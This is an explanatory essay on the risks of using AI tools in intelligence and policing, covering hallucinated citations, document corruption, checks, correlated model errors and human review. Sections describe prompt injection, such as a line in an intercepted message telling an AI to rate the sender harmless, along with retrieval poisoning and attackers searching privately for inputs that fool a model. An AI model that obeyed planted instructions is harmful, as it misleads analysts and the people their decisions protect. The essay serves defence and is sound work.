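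MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the false match had come from. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that an officer had found the match through a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that he had just learned the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported eight inaccuracies in the force's work, including the invented match, in a letter to the Home Secretary that month. He concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already wanted. The Home Secretary told the Commons that several of the force's claims about Maccabi supporters' behaviour in Amsterdam in 2024 were exaggerated or untrue. Copilot probably didn't cause the ban, since officers already wanted it and had plenty of other material. But nobody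 who handled the document checked the match against a fixture list.

The other failure was that the force took until January to discover where one sentence had come from. If the officer had saved Copilot's answer with the file, Guildford could have found out before he spoke to Parliament. Asking Copilot the same question again would have been a poor substitute, because it can give a different answer each time.

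### How retrieval and citation work

Researchers call the West Ham match a hallucination, meaning a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the model's sources. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.

In a typical system, the software first splits every document into passages of a few hundred words. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages about similar subjects get similar lists. When an officer asks a question, the software turns that into numbers too and compares it with each passage:

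similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for the passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for their size. A score of 1 means the closest possible match. The software places the ten or so highest-scoring passages in front of the question and instructs the model to answer from them and cite the ones it used.

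A high search score shows that a passage is about the right subject, not that it supports any particular answer. "The ship is carrying centrifuge parts" and "Inspectors found no centrifuge parts on the ship" both closely match a question about centrifuge parts. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a report of the parts from the next paragraph, which warns that the informant has lied before. Searches also miss documents. If a sound answer needs three documents and the search finds each one 90% of the time, it finds all three only about 73% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

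Even when a model has been given sources, it can cite a real passage for a sentence that the passage doesn't support, because many systems write citations in the same way as any other text. These errors are harder to catch than invented sources. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. A clerk with a legal database can find errors like that in an hour. Other cases were real but did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the argument, and somebody had to read them to discover that.

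### How often citations fail

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve real cases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but far less than some vendors' advertising had suggested.

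The pattern is similar in medicine. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) split models' answers into single statements and checked each against its cited source. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported by the source, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

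Both studies tested models that are now old. *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, with follow-up questions in the same conversation. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Web search reduced invented references more than it reduced claims that a real reference did not support. The test was meant to be hard, so the rate on routine questions should be lower, and this autumn's models may well do better. They guess less often on *AA-Omniscience*, but that test gives them no documents to cite.

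An unsupported claim can still be true. A model may reproduce a correct dose from its training data but cite the wrong paper for it, which a doctor might regard as a clerical error. A wrong citation matters more in intelligence, because the officer needs to know whether the claim came from an intercept, a rival's press office or an informant with a grudge.

Small error rates also add up over a long report. If each of 20 cited claims independently has a 97% chance of being properly supported, there is a 54% chance that all 20 are.

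### What twenty edits do to a document

The published accounts blame the analyst's first use of AI for the error about the ship. The second use only reformatted the finding, but a model can also change a document's contents when rewriting it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the extent of such changes.

The three Microsoft researchers used real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and crystal structures. To score edits without a person marking each one, they chose edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. The researchers ran ten such pairs of edits in a row, 20 edits in all, and compared the result with the original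 using software written for each type of document. The software ignores harmless changes, such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg, but penalises changing 200 g to 800 g.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These were the best of the 19 models, and they lost about 25% on average, compared with about 50% across all 19. The damage slows as the edits go on, perhaps because the most fragile parts of a document are lost first. If Gemini had kept losing 3.2% of what remained on every round trip, it would have ended at 72% instead of 81%.

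Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe. A reader can easily miss them, because a document with one altered quantity looks as tidy as a correct one. Asking another model whether anything important has changed may not help much. When the researchers replaced their own software with GPT 5.4 and other general-purpose measures of similarity, none captured more than a quarter of the variation in the scores. Giving four OpenAI models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code made the results about 6 points worse on average, although the researchers say a better-designed set of tools might work better.

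The 25% comes from a weighted measure of similarity, so it is not the share of sentences that become false. The edits were also deliberately demanding, and few analysts restructure a report 20 times. The models date from early 2026 or before. Results varied widely by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code with almost no loss, while Gemini, the best model overall, reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

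A desk can avoid much of this damage by making each new version from the original instead of the previous version, so that errors don't build up, and by having ordinary software list every name, number and date that changed. It may not need a model at all for a job like the second one in the ship case, because a template can add headings to an analyst's text without changing the wording.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

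In the cases so far, nobody was trying to mislead the tool. But an opponent who knows that a desk uses one can try prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the model in an email, web page or document. An intercepted message might include a line telling any AI system that reads it to rate the sender as harmless. A human analyst would find the line suspicious, but a model may follow it.

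This works because a language model receives the desk's instructions, the officer's question and the intercepted message as a single sequence of tokens. They all go through the same calculation, and nothing in it firmly marks one part as a command and another as material to examine. Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by sending commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warns that language models may never have an equally complete fix.

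Developers can train models to give the desk's instructions priority, or put markers around untrusted text. Both help against careless attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

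A stronger approach, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), uses one model that sees only the user's request and writes a plan, and another that reads the untrusted documents but can't take any action. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks the source of each piece of information. If the plan is to summarise an email for the officer, a line in the email can't cause the system to forward secret files, because forwarding isn't in the plan. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with a provable guarantee against such diversions, compared with 84% for a system with no defence.

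That is a small drawback for an assistant that sends emails and books flights. Separation does less for a judgement tool, where the dangerous output is often one that the plan allows. If planted text causes the reading model to mark a real warning "file", the software passes the answer on because "file" is an allowed answer. The researchers accept that their design does not stop planted text from distorting a summary. Separation can protect the desk's other files and stop the tool from taking actions that nobody requested, but the desk still needs another way to check the judgement, such as a guard that doesn't read the same text.

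### Poisoned sources and forged documents

An opponent can also deceive the tool without giving it instructions, by publishing false claims where it searches. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2025) added five false passages per question to a collection of millions, and the systems they tested gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection, because retrieval selects the passages that best match the question, and the false ones were written to match it.

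It is harder to say how well this works on the open web. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a pro-Russian network called Pravda 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of only 5% in a test of four chatbots. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The chatbots in that test cited the network mostly on topics where reliable outlets had published little. This is reassuring for someone asking about a major election, but much less so for an analyst asking about an obscure militia, because an opponent may have written most of the available material.

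Copies make the problem worse because they look like corroboration. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 1%, and a given report is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one isn't. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵), which raises the chance to about 71%. If four are copies of the fifth, the odds only triple, and the chance is about 3%. A tool that counts reports can't distinguish these cases without information on where each report came from.

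News coverage of the Chinese ship is an innocent example. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other outlets named above all relayed CNN, so together they provide about as much evidence as CNN alone. The story also lost details as people rewrote it, as happens when models rewrite text. CNN's opening lines mention components of a nuclear weapons programme, which The New Republic called "nuclear weapons materials".

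Forged documents cause similar trouble, and they fooled agencies long before AI. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government gave UN nuclear inspectors a set of letters about uranium sales from Niger. The inspectors compared the letters with records that the forger did not control and soon found that they were forged, partly because names and titles did not match the officials who held those posts at the time. A language model can help to find such mismatches if it has the records. If it has only the letters, it can judge little more than whether they read like real ones, and generative AI now makes it easy for a forger to write letters that do.

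### When the opponent chooses the case

An opponent can raise a tool's failure rate just by sending more deceptions, as in the first section, but a patient opponent can raise it much further by looking for the deception that works best.

Suppose a tool is fooled by 1 in 200 false reports, and an opponent who needs only one success sends 500 different versions. If each version's chance of success is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

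Repeated attempts at prompt injection are not really independent. In a test reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded in about 34% of cases, and at least one of a hundred in about 63%. Independent attempts would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so some targets evidently resisted every attempt. Newer models may resist more. But a buyer who saw only the 5% figure would have greatly underestimated what a persistent attacker could do.

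If the desk uses a commercial model, an opponent can buy access to the same one, try thousands of versions of a report in private, and send only the one that worked. The desk then sees none of the failed attempts, only a single report that the tool is likely to get wrong. The opponent's copy won't have the same instructions and documents as the desk's, which makes the search less reliable, but it would be unwise to depend on that.

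For planted evidence, a tester should report how much effort it took to fool the tool and the share of targets on which that effort succeeded. The average result on ordinary reports is still useful for planning the analysts' workload.

### Evidence the tool never saw

A tool can read every document it is given correctly and still be wrong because it lacked the one that mattered. The senators who asked about the ship also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a US strike at Minab, Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. If that note was in a file that never reached the model, a better model would not have helped. However, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people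 familiar with the bombing who hold people responsible for the missile strike, which killed more than 150. Gulf News points out that the senators' material doesn't independently establish either the Minab failure or the one involving the ship.

Evidence can be missing for many ordinary reasons. The tool may lack clearance for a file or be unable to open a scanned page. A report may still be waiting for a translator, or the search may have ranked it eleventh when the model reads only the first ten results. The model is usually not told that anything is missing, so it writes as confidently as it would with all the evidence.

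This makes a sentence like "there are no reports of explosives" hard to interpret. Suppose the chance of an attack is p before the search, and the search would find a report of a real plot with probability d. If it finds nothing, and harmless cases never produce such reports, the chance becomes:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and the search would find nine plots in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance of a plot to about 1%. If the search would find only two in ten, the chance is still about 8%, and the officer has learned very little. The tool may write the same sentence in both cases, so the officer needs to know where it looked to judge how much finding nothing lowers the chance.

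### A record from claim to source

The embassy desk can deal with several of these problems by recording the provenance of each claim, meaning the sources and steps that produced it. Intelligence Community Directive 206 already requires US analysts to cite their sources, but a report that an analyst has partly delegated to AI needs a fuller record. Here is a fictional example for a claim like the one about the ship.

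| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cargo includes parts for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Source | Manifest, line 14, which lists "industrial valves"; no other document names the cargo |
| AI steps | A model read the manifest and six intercepts and identified the cargo; a second run formatted the report |
| Human checks | Nobody has compared the claim with line 14 |
| Originals | Manifest, intercepts, the analyst's questions and both of the model's answers, all attached |
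| Not seen | Two intercepts awaiting translation; photographs of the ship |

An officer planning a boarding could see in a minute that the claim depends on how a model interpreted two words, and could ask an engineer about valves.

The source has to be a particular passage, since an officer given a link to a 90-page file would still have to search it for the evidence. If a claim is the tool's own inference, the record should identify it as one and list the facts behind it. The mark on each AI step also needs to show what the AI did, such as correcting the spelling or identifying the cargo. With so many people using the Pentagon's portal, a general label such as "AI-assisted" would soon appear on nearly everything, and readers would stop noticing it.

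The desk should keep originals because web pages change. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the contents, which reveals any later alteration. A fingerprint can't show that a document was genuine when it arrived. Many readers of a report aren't cleared to see the intercepts behind it. For them, the record can name the file and someone with clearance who has read it, though they have to take that person's word.

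Ordinary software should write as much of the record as possible, because it can log which files it opened, which ones failed, what it searched for and which passages it left out. A model asked what it missed will write a plausible list that may have little to do with what happened. The software can list only the gaps it can detect, so it will not list a document that nobody collected.

The strongest objection is that all this takes time, and an analyst in a war has very little. If software keeps the record, most of it takes none of the analyst's time. Comparing claims with their sources takes effort, but analysts can start with the claims that would change what somebody does. In the ship case, the only such claim was about the cargo, and the analyst already had intelligence about the manifest.

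## Checks and fallbacks around the model

An officer who compares the claim about the ship's cargo with line 14 of the manifest is checking the model's work from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby would build the whole system around such checks, because they expect the AI part to fail sometimes and don't believe anyone can understand it well enough to rule out failure.

Testing can't make up for that if the model has a huge number of rare faults. In the June 2025 revision of *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically all the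 faults in the first system and can fix them. In the second, they will have seen about 1% of the faults, and fixing those will barely change the failure rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that language models are like the system with 100,000 faults, and that newer models will therefore make fewer minor mistakes but almost as many serious ones. Nobody has measured whether this is true. Many AI developers are more hopeful, and try to make the model itself trustworthy through training, instructions and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this "safe AI" and prefer "safe use of AI". A desk can pursue both, since a better model leaves fewer errors for the checks to catch.

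### Guards that need no AI

A guard is a separate component that checks or limits an output before it takes effect. Bloomfield and Rushby's simplest example is a drone that an AI system flies inside a permitted area. An ordinary navigation system tracks the drone's position, and an ordinary autopilot takes over if the drone reaches the boundary. The guard doesn't depend on how well the AI flies, so engineers can show that the drone will stay inside the area without knowing anything about the AI.

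The embassy desk could put a software guard like this on its messages to the armed guards at an embassy. The software would release a message only if it came from an approved list and carried the reference numbers of reports from two different sources. It would not read any prose. One invented report would never be enough to send armed men into a building, although the software couldn't check whether two reports were true.

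Many useful guards can't be this simple. A self-driving car's guard can check a planned path against the positions of nearby pedestrians, but the car needs AI to find the pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on that software's output would have had the same wrong information.

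Simple software checks can't reliably prevent the desk's worst error, which is filing away a report of a real attack. Software could refuse to file anything that contains "bomb" or "embassy", but it would miss a threat if an informant wrote that the cousins will bring the wedding gift to the house with the blue gate. Recognising that threat requires understanding language, so another AI system or a person would have to do the check.

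Developers can also put a check inside the model, for example by instructing it to look again for hidden threats before it answers. This may help, but a model that took the wedding gift literally the first time may well do so again. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that as models improve, people will rely on these internal "guardrails" and drop the external checks.

### Several layers, each with a narrow job

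A guard can also cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that automatic emergency braking may stop a car unnecessarily and cause a crash from behind. They suggest a safety system between the main driving system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake can't recognise boxes, so it would stop the car hard at the last moment. The middle system also uses AI, but with a simpler model of the road. It would detect a possible danger and change lanes early, so the emergency brake wouldn't be needed.

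Nuclear power stations use a similar defence in depth. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. The safety case rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system only has to keep disruptive, expensive shutdowns rare, so modest evidence that it works is enough.

At the embassy desk, a second model could send badly supported warnings back for more evidence before the desk applies the two-source rule. The rule would still apply to any the model missed. But sending too many back would delay real warnings, so the desk has to design the model and the rule together.

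Guards also work better in narrow conditions. If two reports put a cargo ship 300 nautical miles apart within five hours, it would have had to travel at at least 60 knots, and simple software can reject that. The same software cannot check an informant's letter. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a collection of guards, each built for one narrow set of conditions, and a selector that detects which conditions apply. At the desk, the selector could use the type of file, which is much easier to determine than what the file means.

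### GPT-4 as planner and as judge

Samani and Atkeson use a 2023 experiment to show how much the choice of check matters. Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve 100 problems in which a robot had to rearrange blocks. Its first plan was valid for 40. The researchers then added a validator, an ordinary program that checks that every step follows the rules and that the plan reaches the goal. When a plan failed, the validator sent feedback to GPT-4, which tried again. This raised the number of valid plans to 88.

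In another version, GPT-4 judged its own plans, and only 55 of the final plans were valid. As mentioned earlier, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, so as a guard it would have stopped only seven of them, while the validator would have stopped all 45. GPT-4 also rejected one valid plan.

Later work shows that this was partly a problem with the instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the model the conditions for every action and told it to check the plan one step at a time. With no outside validator, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Taking the majority verdict of five critiques brought the success rate close to that achieved with a perfect validator. Self-critique helped less on harder problems, raising the success rate from 18.9% to 32.8%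 on deliveries of up to eight packages between four cities.

Those models date from October 2024, and planning has improved a lot since. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In a later revision of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. The researchers could identify the 115 it failed, nearly a third, because a validator checked every plan. They didn't ask the models to judge plans, so their results don't show whether a current model would accept as many bad ones as GPT-4 did.

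A validator can block a model's invalid outputs, but it can't supply good ones. In one experiment in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), a validator limited models to legal moves, and none of them solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-mini made about 47 moves on average and ended about six moves closer to the solution.

Somebody also has to translate the plan into a form that the validator can read. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) tested models on this translation, and GPT-5 reached the right verdict about 96% of the time. But some of its translations passed the check without fully matching the original plan. Even a perfect validator can therefore approve a plan that differs from the one proposed, so a person should compare the translation with the original when an error would be serious.

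### Two checks with a shared weakness

When no validator exists, the easiest substitute is another model. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of errors (5% × 5%), one-twentieth as many as one check alone.

Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a bad translation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a simple formula shows what it does:

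joint miss rate = s·m + ((1 − s)·m)²

If two checks each miss 5% of errors, and 20% of each check's misses have a cause that makes the other check fail too, then both miss 1% of errors for that shared reason (20% of 5%). Each misses another 4% independently, so both miss a further 0.16% by chance (4% × 4%). Together they miss about 1.2% of errors, nearly five times the 0.25% expected if all their misses were independent.

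| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

When the checks share a fifth of their misses, a third check barely helps, and adding more checks like these can't bring the rate below 1%. Each extra check can also add false alarms. If two checks each wrongly stop 2% of good reports, and their false alarms are independent, together they wrongly stop about 4%.

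The table treats s as known, but s is very hard to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different components together are usually more reliable than one, and that evidence can support modest confidence in their independence. But they see no feasible way to establish independence to the level that a critical system needs. Some cases are hard for every checker, so all the checks may fail on them together, and an opponent will look for those cases.

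### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error.

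Newer tests have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since the panel included weaker models and a user may not know in advance which model is best. Even so, the 15 models did not cancel out each other's mistakes as well as one might have hoped.

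In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on six of 46 difficult questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each had usually given that answer on most of its repeated runs. Checking whether a model repeats its answer, or whether models from different companies agree, would not have exposed those mistakes. The sample was very small, though, and the overlap between some models was not statistically significant.

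The forecasting evidence is closer to intelligence work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For several forecasters of equal accuracy with no overall bias, averaging changes the mean squared error as follows:

error of the average = error of one × (1 + (n − 1)·r) / n

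Here n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging three forecasts removes only about 15% of the error when the correlation is 0.77, compared with two-thirds when it is zero.

The paper cites earlier research that puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but I would not rely too heavily on comparing models with that figure. An event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however independently they worked, so the correlation depends partly on the questions. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

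### Models that judge other models

Shared errors also distort scores when one model marks another's work. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The model marking it has the right answers to those 70 and to 20 more, and wrong answers to the other 10. If both models give the same wrong answer to six of those 10, the judge marks those six as correct and gives a score of 76% instead of 70%.

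Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, and especially of models from the same company. They scored more accurate models too low, because a judge gives no credit for a right answer that it misclassifies as wrong. A desk that uses a cheap model to check an expensive model's answers may therefore block some of the best ones.

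Bloomfield and Rushby want AI checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Such a checker makes sense when checking is easier than solving, as with a finished sudoku. But deciding whether somebody else's assessment of an informant is right seems about as hard as assessing the informant yourself, so a desk with a more reliable model should probably use it to make the judgement in the first place.

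Disagreement between models is still useful as a warning. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a rule that sent every disagreement to a lawyer would have missed very few mistakes, though it might also have sent the lawyer most of the questions. For the desk, a second model is probably more useful if it has different evidence. A model given the ship's position data can contradict one given the intercepts, but two models given the same bad translation will probably agree.

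### What a check can settle

How much these checks and fallbacks help depends on what the tool has to judge. A single assessment of a suspicious ship may contain several claims that need quite different checks.

| Claim | What can check it | How a wrong claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The ship can reach the port by Friday | A calculation from distance and speed | Somebody entered the wrong position |
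| The ship stopped at another port in May | Port records or satellite images | The record is forged or incomplete |
| The captain means to give the cargo to a militia | Another judgement | The second judge makes the same mistake |

A program can always answer the question about Friday correctly if its inputs are right. The port authority's records are less reliable, but their errors have little to do with the model's, so both are unlikely to be wrong at the same time. To check the captain's intentions, the desk can only ask another model or a person, and either may believe the same false story as the first model.

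Suppose a tool makes 100 serious errors a year: 10 in calculations, 30 in facts that records could correct, and 60 in judgements like the one about the captain. If the checks catch 99% of the calculation errors, 90% of the factual errors and 30% of the errors of judgement, about 45 errors remain, of which 42 are errors of judgement. Perfect checks on calculations and facts would remove only about three more.

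I made up those figures, but many security assessments depend mainly on somebody's intentions, and external checks help least with these assessments. Bloomfield and Rushby find the same problem with AI that proposes strategies for real-world situations. They see no automatic way to check such a strategy beforehand except with a different AI system.

A desk can make some judgements easier to check by breaking them into smaller claims. If the captain means to deliver the cargo to a militia, he probably needs a crane, a meeting place and someone to receive it. Records or sensors might confirm each of these. The assessment then depends less on the tool's estimate of the captain's intentions, although someone still has to decide whether a crane and a meeting place indicate an arms delivery or an ordinary sale of machinery.

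### Letting past performance decide

The desk can also rely on the tool more for some tasks than for others. Samani and Atkeson list six ways a system can change its reliance on a model, and argue that each change should be based on evidence of the model's past performance. At the embassy desk, the six ways might look like this.

| What can change | Example at the desk | Evidence to use |
|---|---|---|
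| Assignment: who makes the judgement | Analysts take all reports in one language | Error rates of the tool and the analysts in that language |
| Influence: how much weight the tool gets | The tool's probability counts for a third of a combined estimate | Past errors of each source on the same reports, including shared ones |
| Invocation: when to ask the tool | Analysts ask only when they are stuck | How often its answers improved their decisions |
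| Oversight: whether to check before use | A person reads every "file" mark from one source | The tool's error rate and the checker's |
| Persistence: how long an answer stays in use | Assessments lapse after 12 hours | How often older assessments still held |
| Latitude: what the tool may choose | It may mark reports "act" but not "file" | Tests outside live work |

Each change depends on something other than the tool. The desk can take reports away from the tool only if someone else can read them, and it can restrict the tool's choices only if separate software enforces the limit.

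The method also has to count the checker's mistakes. In the blocks experiment, a GPT-4 judge would have prevented seven bad plans and lost one good one over 100 checks. If a bad plan costs $1,000, a check costs $20 and losing a good plan costs $500, the judge saves $7,000 and costs $2,500, so it is worth using. If a bad plan costs only $300, the judge saves $2,100, which is less than it costs. A poor check can therefore be worth using, provided nobody mistakes it for a validator.

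There is still little evidence that this approach improves results. In one study that Samani and Atkeson review, software searching for good experimental settings queried a model when it got stuck, and did so sooner if earlier suggestions had worked. The best values it found were up to 67% higher than those from a search that relied on the model alone. This is a good reason not to leave the whole search to the model, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjusting when to query it. Another study made the more relevant comparison, testing its software against a version that always used the model's advice. The software did as well as that version when the advice was good and better when it was bad.

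These systems get quick feedback on whether the model was right, but the embassy desk usually doesn't. It gets about four reports of real attacks a year, so a tool that misses one in ten will miss one every two and a half years on average. Samani and Atkeson rightly advise checking a random sample even when a tool has a good record, because otherwise nobody would notice a decline. But if the desk checks a random 2% of its reports, the sample will include a report of a real attack only about once in 12 years. The desk can therefore learn a lot from the tool's record about how often it gives faulty citations, but very little about how often it misses real attacks, which is the error the desk fears most.

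An opponent can also deliberately build up a good record. Double agents have long supplied true information so that people would believe a later lie, and the same tactic works against any system that relaxes its checks after a run of successes. Samani and Atkeson recommend a separate verified mechanism, such as a validator, for errors that matter even when they are rare. The desk should keep its two-source rule however well the tool has performed.

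### When delay or silence does harm too

When a check blocks an output or a tool returns no answer, the system needs a fallback. A train can usually stop safely, but an embassy desk has no such safe option. If it does nothing, people may die without warning, and if it sends armed guards to search the neighbourhood, they may shoot somebody harmless.

A good fallback is often a small precaution that the desk can reverse. Suppose a blocked report has a 1 in 300 chance of being about a real attack, and an attack would cause $10 million in harm. The desk can use these figures to compare its options before anyone has read the report.

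| Response | Cost of the response | Harm it prevents in a real attack | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | None | $33,000 |
| Close the gate and keep staff inside for two hours | $3,000 | 80% | $10,000 |
| Send armed guards to search nearby houses | $200,000 | 95% | $202,000 |

On these invented figures, closing the gate is by far the cheapest option, but it is worth doing only when the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 2,700. The chance for an average report at this desk is 1 in 3,000, so closing the gate for every unread report would be a mistake.

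The fallback also has to start in time, as Samani and Atkeson point out for systems that hand control to a backup. Suppose an attack could come two hours after a report arrives, an analyst needs 40 minutes to read it and the embassy needs 20 minutes to close. The desk must then pass the report to a free analyst within an hour. If two analysts already have 12 such reports ahead of it, the wait is four hours. Handing the report to an analyst then no longer works as a fallback, and the embassy has to close before anyone reads it.

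Opponents will learn what triggers the precaution, so the desk should consider what would happen if someone triggered it every day. A few alarming messages could keep an embassy shut for a week, and staff might start to ignore the warnings. The desk could limit how often the gate closes automatically and call in extra analysts when it reaches that limit. It should also make sure that the tool and its fallback don't share a weakness. A second model on the same cloud service would fail in the same outage, and an analyst who can only open reports through the tool can't take over when the tool is down.

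Adding a fallback doesn't make it safe to rely on the tool when both waiting and acting could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The best that designers can do then may be to give people more time to check an assessment before anyone has to act on it, for instance with better shelters or with forces that can survive an attack.

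## Human review and when it works

Extra time to check an assessment is only useful if the reviewer can find its errors. Agencies often promise that a human will review an AI system's output. Most of the good evidence on how well this works comes from experiments with doctors, who miss many of the mistakes and also reject a fair amount of good advice.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an analyst reviews every report that the embassy desk's tool marks "file", and one of them contains the informant's line about the wedding gift. To catch a mistake, she needs to see the original report, because she would have no reason to object if she read only a summary that left out the gift. She also needs time to read the report and enough knowledge of the informant to find the line odd. If she objects, the desk has to let her hold the report without first proving that the tool is wrong. She also has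 to believe that the tool might be wrong today, which is hard after 300 correct marks in a row.

Having one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. An expert who sees only the summary will miss the gift, and a novice who reads the original may miss it too. Several people who could have asked for the manifest seem to have missed that the report about the Chinese ship was false.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently. Reviewers are therefore least careful where care is most needed, including with judgements about somebody's intentions, which are usually hard to check.

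### Review as a filter

If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, 2% of cases are still wrong after review (5% × 40%). Suppose a new version is wrong in only 0.5% of cases. If the reviewer still caught 60% of the errors, 0.2% of cases would be wrong after review. But she would find an error in about one case in 333, instead of one in 33, so she may stop looking as hard. If her catch rate fell to 20%, 0.4% of cases would still be wrong, so a tenfold reduction in the tool's errors would produce only a fivefold reduction in errors after review.

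Visual searches provide good evidence for this effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading an AI's assessment is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

Reviewers also change right answers to wrong ones. If e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right answers she spoils, then:

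error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

| Tool's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 1% | 1.4% |

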